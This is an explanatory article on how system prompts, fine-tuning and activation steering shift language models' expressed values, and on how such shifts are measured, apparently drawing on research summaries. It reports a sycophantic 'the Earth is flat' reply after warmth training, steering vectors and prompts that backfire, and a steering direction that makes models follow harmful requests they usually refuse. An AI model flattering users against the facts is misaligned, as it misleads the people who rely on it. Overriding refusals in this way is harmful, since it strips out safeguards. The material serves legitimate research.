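# How reliably prompts and fine-tuning move a language model's expressed values in the intended direction

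## Expressed values and the three ways to change them

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of their replies involve a judgement about what matters. A student who asks for career advice will get an answer that leans toward salary, family, or enjoying the work, whether or not the developer planned it. Developers try to shape these judgements by writing documents that describe the character they want, and companies that build products on a model may want a warmer tone or fewer warnings.

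Developers have three main ways to change a model's expressed values. They can write instructions that come before the conversation, train the model further, or alter the numbers inside it while it writes. How reliably these methods produce the intended change is an open question, even for a company with full access to its own models. Anthropic's July 2026 study, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, lists it as a question for future work.

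### What counts as an expressed value

An expressed value is a value or trait that readers can identify in what a model writes or chooses. The term implies nothing about what lies behind the text. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, counting any consideration about what is good or important that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. A reply can express a value without naming it. For example, if a user complains that their job is a poor match and the assistant suggests reshaping the role, the suggestion expresses personal agency. Models can also express values through choices. Anthropic has given models scenarios in which values conflict and counted which values the responses favored.

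A case where a model's stated values conflict with its answers helps to define "expressed values". Suppose a user asks a model what it cares about, and it says it values honesty above everything. Another user then writes that they have been feeling down and think the Earth is flat, and the same model answers, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" The first reply is invented, but the second comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), which uses it to illustrate what a model may write after training for warmth. This kind of agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

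The first reply expresses honesty, and the second expresses comfort at the expense of honesty. Both are facts about the text, and they don't contradict each other unless someone draws a further conclusion from them, such as whether the model itself values honesty.

The model's claim to prize honesty is a self-description, so it is good evidence of how the model answers questions about itself. It is weaker evidence of anything else, because questionnaire answers can agree poorly with the replies a model favors in ordinary use. The flat-Earth reply also doesn't show that the model is unable to answer correctly. It may well do so in a geography quiz, and the warmer models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

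Style is also distinct from expressed values. A reply could open with "I'm so sorry to hear that" whether or not it went on to explain that the Earth is a sphere. A test that scored only tone would give both versions the same mark.

That leaves disposition, a standing tendency that would show across many situations. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) borrows two terms from psychology. A value state is what shows in a particular situation, and a value trait is the latent disposition. The paper studies only states. One flat-Earth reply is one state. Hundreds of replies to varied questions would support a forecast of the next reply, but not a conclusion about what inside the model produces it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that conversations alone, including those in their own data, cannot fully settle what the underlying values are.

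### Warmth, caution and candor

A user who plans to leave an office job and put their savings into a café on a side street might ask an assistant what it thinks of the plan.

Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. Its signals are friendliness, trustworthiness and sociability. A warm reply might be, "What an exciting thing to be planning. After nine years in that office I can see why it matters to you, and I'd love to help you get it right."

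Caution means guarding against possible harm by warning, suggesting safeguards or declining to help. Anthropic places it opposite deference, which is going along with what the user wants. An example of a cautious reply is "Before you resign, set aside six months of living costs and have a lawyer read the lease." More caution is not always better, so anyone who wants a more cautious model has to decide how much is enough. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, Askell and Carlsmith list many ways of being too cautious, such as refusing a reasonable request because of a very unlikely harm or lecturing someone who did not ask for ethical guidance.

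Candor means telling the user what the evidence supports, including the unwelcome parts and how uncertain it is. A candid reply might be, "Your forecast needs 200 customers a day, and I doubt a side street will bring them. I don't know your town, though, so check that number with the shops nearby." Askell and Carlsmith ask for much the same under the heading of honesty, which they balance with tact by asking the model to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". They want it to make only sincere assertions, match its confidence to the evidence, and volunteer useful information.

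Anthropic's study uses "candor" more narrowly, to mean emphasizing the model's own uncertainty instead of giving a polished, confident answer. Blunt criticism of a user's work counts as rigor, which the study opposes to warmth. So a model could become franker in the everyday sense and hardly move on Anthropic's candor scale. "Hedging" causes similar confusion, because a casual reader may use it both for a model's doubt about its own forecast, which the study classes as candor, and for a warning about the user's savings, which it classes as caution.

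Nothing stops a single reply from being warm, cautious and candid at once.

### Two ways of listing values

Researchers need a longer list of values to notice what else changes when a developer changes one trait. One widely used list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. Schwartz derives ten values from the needs of the body, social interaction and group survival.

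| Value | Goal | Side of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
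| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The order matters because the list forms a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighboring values share a motive, while values on opposite sides conflict. For instance, seeking success for oneself fits well with seeking status but tends to get in the way of helping others. Two dimensions summarize the circle: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations. Schwartz (2022) notes that people do pursue opposing values, but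 through different acts and at different times. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) presents a later version of the theory with 19 values.

If the circle applies to language models, raising one value should also raise its neighbors and lower the values across from it. The theory is about human motives, so only experiments can show whether a model's replies follow the same pattern.

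Huang and colleagues took 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for interpretation more than fact. A language model then listed the values Claude expressed in each conversation. The researchers sorted the resulting 3,307 distinct values into five groups: practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. The most common values were helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%, followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness.

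This profile resembles that of a person at work, and Schwartz's ten human values describe it poorly. Huang and colleagues found a counterpart in their list for each of Schwartz's values, but few of the human frameworks they examined included anything like logical coherence. They also found that Claude tends to state its values explicitly when it resists or reframes a request and leaves them implicit in routine help, so counting only explicit statements would miss much of what its replies express. The list also has weaknesses, since it covers only one company's models and a Claude model did the labeling.

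Because three thousand values are too many to track, Anthropic's 2026 study merged them into 339, labeled 309,815 newer conversations, and looked for values that tend to appear together. This produced four scales: deference against caution, warmth against rigor, depth against brevity, and candor against execution. The scales capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, so those values can change a great deal without the change showing on any scale. The oppositions also differ in kind from Schwartz's. Warmth and rigor sit at opposite ends because Claude's replies with more of one usually have less of the other, a habit that could change with the next model.

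### Why survey items written for people suit chatbots poorly

Psychologists usually measure Schwartz's values with questionnaires, and researchers have often given the same questionnaires to language models. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, object to this because the items presuppose an agent with coherent preferences about the world, the resulting scores are hard to interpret, and many of the values have no natural place in a conversation with an assistant. For example, one item concerns wanting to be spoiled, which would be hard to express in a helpful reply to a tax question.

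A good test is reliable, meaning its scores are consistent, and valid, meaning it measures what its designers intended. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that a test must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability doesn't guarantee validity. Scores can look consistent just because someone agrees with every item, so personality tests mix items such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person would agree with the first and disagree with the second, rather than agree with both.

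Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this design on 56 models and compared them with 20,993 people. A tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, whatever the item was about, accounted for 81–90% of the variation among the models, compared with 9–16% among people. Five models gave the same number for every item. The ten proprietary models showed less of this bias than the open ones, but still showed some.

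Wording is also a problem. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that standard questionnaire items contain cues that let a model recognize which trait is being tested and give the socially desirable answer.

The case against the questionnaires is strong, but Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk-taking, so extending their result to values is an inference. The case also applies more to the questionnaire format than to Schwartz's ten values. Chen and Shen keep those values but have models rate concrete actions in described situations, where some actions support a value and others violate it. This avoids part of the problem, since a model that rates every action favorably will not score high on every value.

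### How a model is trained, and what each tool changes

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. During training, the developer runs the model on a vast amount of text and adjusts the weights to make each token that actually comes next slightly more likely. The result is a base model. If given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because either could follow in a document. Further training on conversations turns it into an instruct model, the kind people chat with.

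A system prompt is text that a developer, or a company using the model, places before the conversation without changing the model's weights. The model processes this text with the rest of the conversation, and earlier training has made the model likely to follow instructions in that position. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of an airline whose customer-service prompt forbids any discussion of the current weather. A prompt can also assign a persona with its own name and personality. A new conversation without the prompt starts from the model's usual behavior.

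Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model's weights by continuing its training on example replies, which it learns to imitate token by token. For the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues took real conversations, had each of the assistant's replies rewritten in a warmer style, and trained five models on the results. They asked for rewrites that added empathy, caring language and validation of the user's feelings but kept every factual detail the same. The examples were meant to teach only a style, though a model may also learn things its trainers didn't intend.

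Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same message. Training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other one, and a setting controls how strongly the model is kept close to its starting point. Arora and colleagues built such pairs from existing collections. They labeled the values in each reply, kept the pairs in which exactly one reply expressed the target value, and marked that reply as preferred even if the original raters had rejected it. However, two replies rarely differ in only one way. If the empathetic replies also tend to be longer or more agreeable, training will favor those traits too.

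Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing resources needed for either kind of training. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small set of added numbers. For example, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 4, the size that Arora and colleagues used, instead trains two thin strips with 32,768 numbers between them, or 0.2% as many. Multiplying the strips together gives a correction to every weight in the grid, so a small adapter can still change behavior a good deal.

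Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it turns text into a prediction. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and after each layer a list of several thousand numbers represents that token in its context. Activations depend on the text being processed, unlike weights, which stay the same across conversations. Activation steering changes the activations as the model generates text, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, at one or more layers. It doesn't change the weights or the user's text.

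All three tools require reading many replies and recording which values they express. An LLM judge usually does this. It is a second language model that receives a reply with a written rubric and returns a label or a score. Arora and colleagues used a small Mistral model to label values this way, and human annotators confirmed its labels for violence far more often than its labels for empathy.

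## How to tell whether a change went the intended way

A change has gone as intended only if the trait moved in the right direction and by the right amount, and nothing else changed with it. Suppose a developer adds a line to the system prompt to make the assistant that judged the café plan warmer, and its replies become friendlier. They may still be too friendly or not friendly enough, and they may no longer express doubt about finding 200 customers a day on a side street.

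A test that scores only warmth before and after a change can't detect a loss of candor. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure intended and unintended changes together. The paper is about steerability, meaning how reliably a model satisfies a wide range of specific requests.

### Steering error and its two components

Chang and colleagues treat each text as a point in a space that has one axis for each trait, running from 0 to 1. Three points matter for any request: the starting text $z_0$, the goal $z^*$, and the outcome $\hat{z}$, which is where the model's text actually lands. Steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the outcome:

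$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat{z} \rVert$$

The distance doesn't tell a developer what went wrong, so they split the miss into two parts. One part lies along the line from the start to the goal. It is miscalibration, too much or too little of the requested change. The other part lies at right angles to that line and consists of side effects. Chang and colleagues call its score orthogonality. If $u$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the start toward the goal, the two scores are:

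$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lvert u \cdot (z^* - \hat{z}) \rvert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}$$

$$\text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert (z^* - \hat{z}) - [u \cdot (z^* - \hat{z})]\,u \rVert}{\lVert \hat{z} - z_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration is a fraction of the movement the user requested, and orthogonality is a fraction of the actual movement. Zero is the best score on both.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the developer asks for more warmth and no other change.

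| | Warmth | Caution | Candor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Goal | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Outcome | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Warmth rose by 0.20 (the target gain), 0.10 less than the 0.30 requested, so miscalibration is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33. Caution rose by 0.05 and candor fell by 0.15, and these unintended changes have a combined length of √(0.05² + 0.15²) = 0.158. The outcome lies 0.255 from the start, so orthogonality is 0.158 / 0.255, or 0.62. The total steering error is √(0.10² + 0.158²) = 0.187. A test of warmth alone would show two-thirds of the requested change but miss the drop in candor, which was three-quarters as large as the gain in warmth.

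Miscalibration has no sign, so a warmth of 0.80 would also score 0.33. A score of 1 could mean that warmth didn't change or that it rose by twice the requested amount, and a higher score could mean that it fell. To tell which way warmth moved, the developer also has to check whether the target gain is positive.

Orthogonality describes the direction of the movement and is a poor guide to its size. If warmth and candor had not changed and caution had risen by only 0.02, orthogonality would be 1, the worst possible score. Orthogonality can also improve while the side effects grow. If warmth had reached 0.70, with caution at 0.60 and candor at 0.55, the unintended movement would have been larger (0.180) but orthogonality lower (0.52), because the text moved further overall. It is safer to report the raw changes next to the ratios.

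Steering error also depends on which traits the evaluator decides to measure and how much weight each one gets, both of which must be settled beforehand. Changes in a trait with no axis don't affect the error, and the formula gives a loss of 0.15 in candor the same weight as a shortfall of 0.15 in warmth. A company building a medical assistant might reasonably want candor to count for more.

### What the steerability study found

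Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite texts and measured four attributes, none of which are values: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. Simple formulas can score all four. Reading difficulty, for example, depends on words per sentence and syllables per word. They chose such attributes so that an LLM judge's mistakes would not be confused with those of the model being tested. The same geometry applies to warmth and candor, but these have no comparable formula, so the measured error would include some error from the judge.

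Chang and colleagues drew source texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and plot summaries, and paired 64 of them with 32 goals each, for 2,048 requests. Each request named three of the four attributes and called for changes of 0.1 to 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scales, with "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. The goals were spread evenly across the space of possible goals, so an unusual request such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as a common one. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were GPT-3.5 through GPT-4.1, o1-mini and o3-mini, and versions of Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

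Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing attribute levels at random. Larger models were better at changing a text by the requested amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion version. Side effects, measured by orthogonality, barely improved with size, and the best median among the Llama models was 0.718. At about 0.71, a text changes as much in unrequested ways as in requested ones, and at least half of that model's rewrites scored that high or higher.

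Many of the side effects followed a pattern. When a request asked for text that was harder to read and left formality alone, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make the text more formal too. The median error was 0.535 for requests that went against this tendency, such as harder to read but less formal, and 0.404 for requests that went along with it.

Better prompts brought the amount of change closer to what was intended. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding specific editing advice and removing an instruction to leave everything else unchanged cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The removed instruction did reduce side effects somewhat, but orthogonality stayed high with every prompt tested.

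Some of the remaining miscalibration may come from the wording, because nobody has defined how much "slightly" is. Chang and colleagues allowed for this by sorting changes into the same broad bands as the wording before scoring them. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), Claude Haiku kept the coarse differences when turning intensity words into numbers but lost the distinctions between similar words, which is a reason to expect trouble with finer instructions.

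In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote system prompts for traits such as empathy at levels from 1 to 10, and three people judged the level of 60 of the prompts. Their judgments differed from the requested level by about one point on average. This shows that a model can describe a level of a trait fairly accurately, but because the three people rated the prompts and not the replies, it doesn't show whether the model also produces that level.

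Chang and colleagues tested whether better rewrites were possible by letting Llama-3.1-8B try each request several times and keeping the attempt with the lowest error. With four attempts, its median error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with a single attempt. The small model could therefore write texts that met the requests more closely, but it seldom did so on the first try. Each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the median error by at most 0.031, so further gains soon required many more attempts.

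### What reinforcement learning fixed

If good rewrites are possible but rare, training might make them common. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, rewarding low steering error. They simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and asked the model to change only one at a time. They then tested it on 1,024 requests with texts it had not seen in training. The table gives mean scores, which are not comparable with the medians from the harder four-attribute task.

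| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training cut the total error by 60%, and nearly all of the improvement was in the amount of change. Orthogonality, which measures side effects, rose slightly. But the original model's figure was misleadingly low because it copied the source text word for word in 13.2% of cases, and unchanged text has no side effects. The trained model was some improvement in this respect, since it stopped copying and made real edits with about the same proportion of side effects.

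Chang and colleagues also report that the trained model controls the two attributes more independently. Before training, orthogonality (lower is better) was 0.114 higher when a request moved the attributes in opposite directions than when it moved them in the same direction. After training, the gap was 0.005. But their figures suggest a less favorable reading, because the gap closed mainly because the model did worse on the easier, same-direction requests. Orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on those requests and barely changed on opposite-direction ones, going from 0.330 to 0.317.

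Rewarding only one goal made the model worse on the other. A model rewarded only for avoiding side effects got orthogonality down to 0.025, but its miscalibration rose to 1.463, worse than before training. A model rewarded only for the right amount of change had more than twice the orthogonality of the original. Developers who tune a model against a single trait score should expect similar declines in what the score doesn't measure.

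Making a text less formal can have the side effect of raising its measured reading level. When asked to make a news story less formal, Chang and colleagues' trained model replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted" and added many filler phrases. Formality fell as requested, but the filler also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading level from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6. A person might not find the slangy version any harder to read, so part of this side effect may come from how the reading-level formula works.

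Newer models still show side effects. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested six commercial models in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, on questions about quitting smoking. Without a system prompt, all six named prescription medicines less often to users who said they were 16 than to adults. A prompt asking for the same core facts for everyone narrowed that gap in every model, by 25 to 62 percentage points. Its other effects varied by model, so a developer who had checked it on only one would have had a poor idea of what it did to the others. Claude Sonnet's average answer grew from 199 words to 350, while Grok's shrank from 622 to 296. Hedging fell in Gemini 2.5 Flash and rose slightly in GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet.

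### An average shift and a reliable one

All of these figures summarize many replies, so they can look good even when many of the replies are bad. Suppose seven replies in ten gain 0.20 in warmth and three lose 0.05. The mean rises by 0.125, although 30% of the replies moved the wrong way. The mean can also match a target that every reply misses. If the target warmth is 0.70, and half the replies score 0.90 while the other half score 0.50, the mean is exactly right but each reply is off by 0.20.

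So it matters whether researchers average the outcomes or the errors. Chang and colleagues compute an error for each rewrite before summarizing, so misses in opposite directions can't cancel out. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead calibrates a steering method so that the mean score over many questions and replies matches a requested level. That is a sensible target for a simulation with thousands of replies, but an individual user sees only a few.

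The clearest evidence that averages hide failures comes from activation steering. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that a steering vector often moved the model away from the intended behavior on some inputs, which they called anti-steerable. In many of their datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each question had one answer that matched the intended behavior and one that didn't, and they measured how steering changed the model's relative preference for the matching answer. They built the steering vectors in seven different ways, and all seven increased that preference on average, but steering decreased it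 on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behavior to 50% for the least reliable.

Random variation in the wording of replies can't explain this result, because Braun and colleagues measured the preference directly from the model's probabilities. But the result covers only one 2023 model and one steering method, and a shift in preference doesn't always change the answer a user would see.

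Prompts can also backfire, including on later models. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave five model families choices such as which of two groups of people to save, then added a short cue in favor of one option, for instance that a thoughtful assistant would favor it. The cues shifted choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark, while repeating the test without a cue shifted them by 2.5 points at most. But among the statistically significant effects, 17.7% went against the cue in the life-saving task, 10.5% in a test of social bias, and almost none in a set of everyday dilemmas.

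These percentages are shares of experimental conditions, each covering many trials, not shares of single replies. They show that a cue can fail systematically for a whole type of question. The failures were also so uneven across models that an average over the five families would not describe either GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek V3.2. On the two tasks where backfires were common, GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off moved against the cue in about three-quarters of the significant effects, while DeepSeek V3.2 almost never did.

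A developer who wants a reliable change needs to know the average shift and the share of prompts on which the trait moved the wrong way. With free-form replies, measuring that share requires several replies per prompt before and after the change, because a single reply can score lower by chance.

### When a side effect is wanted

The framework treats any unrequested movement as an error. A fair objection is that traits may be linked by meaning. Someone who asks for a warmer assistant probably expects it to be more patient too, and wouldn't consider the extra patience a fault. Schwartz's circle would similarly predict that neighboring values move together, and Chen and Shen's Value Alignment Tax measures how other values move when a developer targets one.

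One response is to count only harmful changes. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which compares 23 ways of changing a model's output, most of them forms of activation steering. They score fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and other qualities before and after, and count a change against a method only if the score gets worse. By that standard, none of the activation steering methods they tried on two Gemma 2 models made the models express the target more strongly than their main prompting method did without also doing more damage elsewhere. This approach works well for abilities, where more is better, but not for caution, because an increase may be welcome in one product and a nuisance in another.

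The objection also depends on the assumption that a model's traits are linked in the way their meanings suggest, and some evidence goes against this. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered 14 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters toward each of the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness and extraversion. Steering toward one trait also moved others, as one would expect from their correlations in people, but the pattern differed from a standard account of how these traits group together in humans.

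Chang and colleagues looked at the same issue in Llama-3.1-8B's rewrites. After they allowed for the source text and the request, many of the correlations between attributes had the opposite sign from those in the source texts. The model was therefore not simply copying correlations from the texts it received, although it may have learned some from its training data. They also tested repeated attempts. If the same model can sometimes make the requested change with fewer side effects, the request did not require the additional ones.

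Whether a side effect is welcome depends on what the developer wanted. In the smoking study, Grok 4.3's answers lost an average of 0.61 facts out of seven under the new prompt, excluding a question about pregnancy. Part of this loss was intended, as the prompt banned methods that lack good evidence and mentions of quitting "cold turkey" fell from 56% of answers to 4%. But mentions of health risks also fell, from 83% to 63%, although the prompt included an explicit instruction to mention them. Yousefi and colleagues could distinguish the intended losses from the unintended ones because the prompt's aims were written in the prompt itself.

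The framework can account for wanted side effects in the same way, as long as the developer includes them in the goal before seeing the results. Afterwards, almost any drift can be described as intended. In the example with warmth, caution and candor, the rise in caution is easy to defend because concern for a person often includes warning them. If the goal had included a caution of 0.55 from the start, the total error would have been 0.180 instead of 0.187. The improvement is small because most of the unintended movement was the loss of candor, which warmth doesn't require.

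## System prompts

A developer can add "be warmer" to the system prompt to make the assistant respond more warmly to a user's café plan. Each token of the reply then depends on that line as well as on the user's message.

How much an instruction such as "be warmer" changes the reply depends on what the model has learned to write after such a line. In the documents that train a base model, the line might come before more notes to an actor or the next item in a list of advice, but it seldom comes before a warm answer to a question about a café. Instruction training teaches the model this pattern through many conversations in which the reply follows an earlier instruction.

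Arora and colleagues measured the difference this makes. They prompted eight models to express one of 15 values, including empathy, honesty and humor, and had them write responses to 6,360 prompts about political issues. The table gives the average share of responses in which the target value appeared.

| Model | No value prompt | Value prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| OLMo-2 13B, base | 1.9% | 1.6% |
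| Mistral-nemo 12B, base | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after SFT | 3.0% | 33.8% |
| OLMo-2 13B, after SFT | 2.8% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 2.8% | 16.2% |
| OLMo-2 13B, instruct | 2.7% | 53.8% |
| Mistral-nemo 12B, instruct | 2.8% | 42.9% |

The prompt barely affected the base models but strongly affected the others. Even the most responsive model expressed the requested value in only about half of its texts, partly because the 15 values include deception and violence, which the models rarely expressed even with both a prompt and training.

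*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) compared six models and found that a prompt assigning an expert persona had a larger effect on those with more training in following system prompts. It raised their safety scores more, but also lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge more.

### Prompted and intrinsic values

A model can express a value because a prompt asked for it or without being asked. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind prompted and the second intrinsic, and looks for the difference in the activations of instruct models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

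They started from 26,334 questions that people had put to chatbots. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they collected replies with an empty system prompt and replies with a prompt such as "You value Stimulation" followed by a definition. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the replies in each condition into those that expressed the value and those that didn't. At each layer, Han and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply and subtracted one group's mean from the other's:

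$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{expressed}} - \bar{a}_{\text{not expressed}}$$

This gave two steering vectors for each value, one per condition, that point partly in the same direction. The part they share partly reproduces Schwartz's circle. On a two-dimensional map of the ten shared directions, similar values lie near each other, and the map matches the theory well for its four broad groups. These models therefore represent values with some human-like structure, but their replies may not follow it.

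Han and colleagues compared the vectors' strength by adding each one to Qwen2.5-7B's activations and giving the model Schwartz's questionnaire, once with fixed answer options and once with free-form answers that GPT-4o scored. They also removed each vector's overlap with the other and tested what remained. The table shows the average rise in the target value's score across ten values and five languages.

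| Vector added | Fixed options (6-point scale) | Free-form (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The prompted vector steers more strongly, but most of its lead comes from the fixed-option format. In free-form answers, which are closer to what users see, the two vectors are nearly equal. Because the comparison is between two steering vectors, developers can't use it to judge whether a prompt would work better than further training.

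The prompted vectors share an extra component that has little to do with any particular value. Han and colleagues found it by subtracting the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each of ten values. The differences resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476 (0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction). Adding their common direction made models follow instructions more, including harmful ones they would usually refuse. It also improved compliance with a request about grammatical gender in translation, but it barely helped with strict formatting that seemed to be beyond the models' abilities.

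This suggests that a prompt such as "be warmer" both activates what the model has learned about warmth and makes it more compliant in general. Han and colleagues report that the common direction also had its effect in base models. Instruction training may therefore strengthen a mechanism that already exists after pretraining, which would fit the small but nonzero scores in Arora and colleagues' table.

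Explicit instructions can also make replies less natural and overstate the target value, according to work from 2023 and 2024 cited by Han and colleagues. Their own evidence is limited to vocabulary. When they steered toward achievement, the frequent words included "work" and "project" with the intrinsic vector, and "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted vector. The prompted vector's replies were also slightly more repetitive, with 34.2% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 36.2% for the intrinsic vector. The gap was much wider for the parts unique to each vector, at 20.3% for the prompted vector and 40.2% for the intrinsic one.

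Without any steering, replies written under a value prompt were also less varied than those written without one. A reply that keeps naming a value may well sound as if it takes that value too far, even if it doesn't. For example, a user would probably notice if an answer about a lease included "I really care about your dream" three times.

### Scoring a candidate prompt

Developers usually write several versions of a prompt and need some way to choose between them. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, propose a score for how well a prompt brings out a target value. A program first checks whether the value is present in a piece of dialogue. The model then continues the dialogue under the candidate prompt, and the program checks again. Each dialogue falls into one of four groups:

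- $G$, gained: the value was absent before and present after.
- $R$, retained: it was present both times.
- $L$, lost: it was present before and absent after.
- $N$, neutral: it was absent both times.

The score for value $v$ adds the successes and subtracts the failures. A neutral result costs half as much as a loss, because some values don't fit some conversations:

$$S_v = G + R - L - 0.5N$$

A second formula rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, using the best and worst scores possible for that set of dialogues:

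$$\hat{S}_v = \frac{S_v - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

Abbo and Belpaeme compared two prompts on 1,000 dialogues with Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, an older open model without the usual safety training. They prompted the model for "a short response" as the baseline, and for a short response that aligned with a named value as the candidate. Self-direction was present in 310 of the dialogues at the start. Under the baseline, 175 dialogues gained it, 192 retained it, 118 lost it and 515 stayed neutral. The score $S_v$ adds the gains and retentions, then subtracts the losses and half the neutral dialogues, so it was 175 + 192 − 118 − 257.5 = −8.5. The possible scores ran from −655 to 1,000, so this was 0.39 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The candidate prompt raised the rescaled score to 0.85.

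The average score across Schwartz's ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Every value's score rose, but conformity's rose by only 0.10. In the underlying counts, the target value was present after 55% of the baseline replies and 82% of the candidate's.

These figures are approximate. The program that detects values scored only 0.66 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy (F1) when Abbo and Belpaeme tested it on labeled examples. It also examined each reply together with the preceding turn, so it may sometimes have attributed to the reply a value that came from that turn.

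A more basic limitation is that the score covers only the target value and records it only as present or absent. A prompt that produced heavy-handed replies would score as well as one that produced natural replies, and could score better because it would leave fewer dialogues neutral. A developer who picked the highest-scoring prompt might therefore select for exaggeration. Abbo and Belpaeme suggest measuring the effect on the other values and using numerical ratings.

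*VALUEFLOW* (2026) had several language models rate how strongly texts expressed each of Schwartz's values, from −10 to 10. Ratings of the same text for the same value could run from strongly negative to positive depending on which model gave them, and paraphrasing changed them too. Asking the models to rank texts against each other gave steadier results that agreed better with human labels. When choosing between two prompts, it is therefore probably safer to compare their replies directly than to compare their average ratings.

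### How far value rankings move

Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, tested how easily prompts change the way eight models from three families rank their values. They tried direct instructions, rubrics, worked examples, scenarios, persuasion and personas, and found that scenarios had the strongest effect. The rankings of large models changed much more easily than those of small ones.

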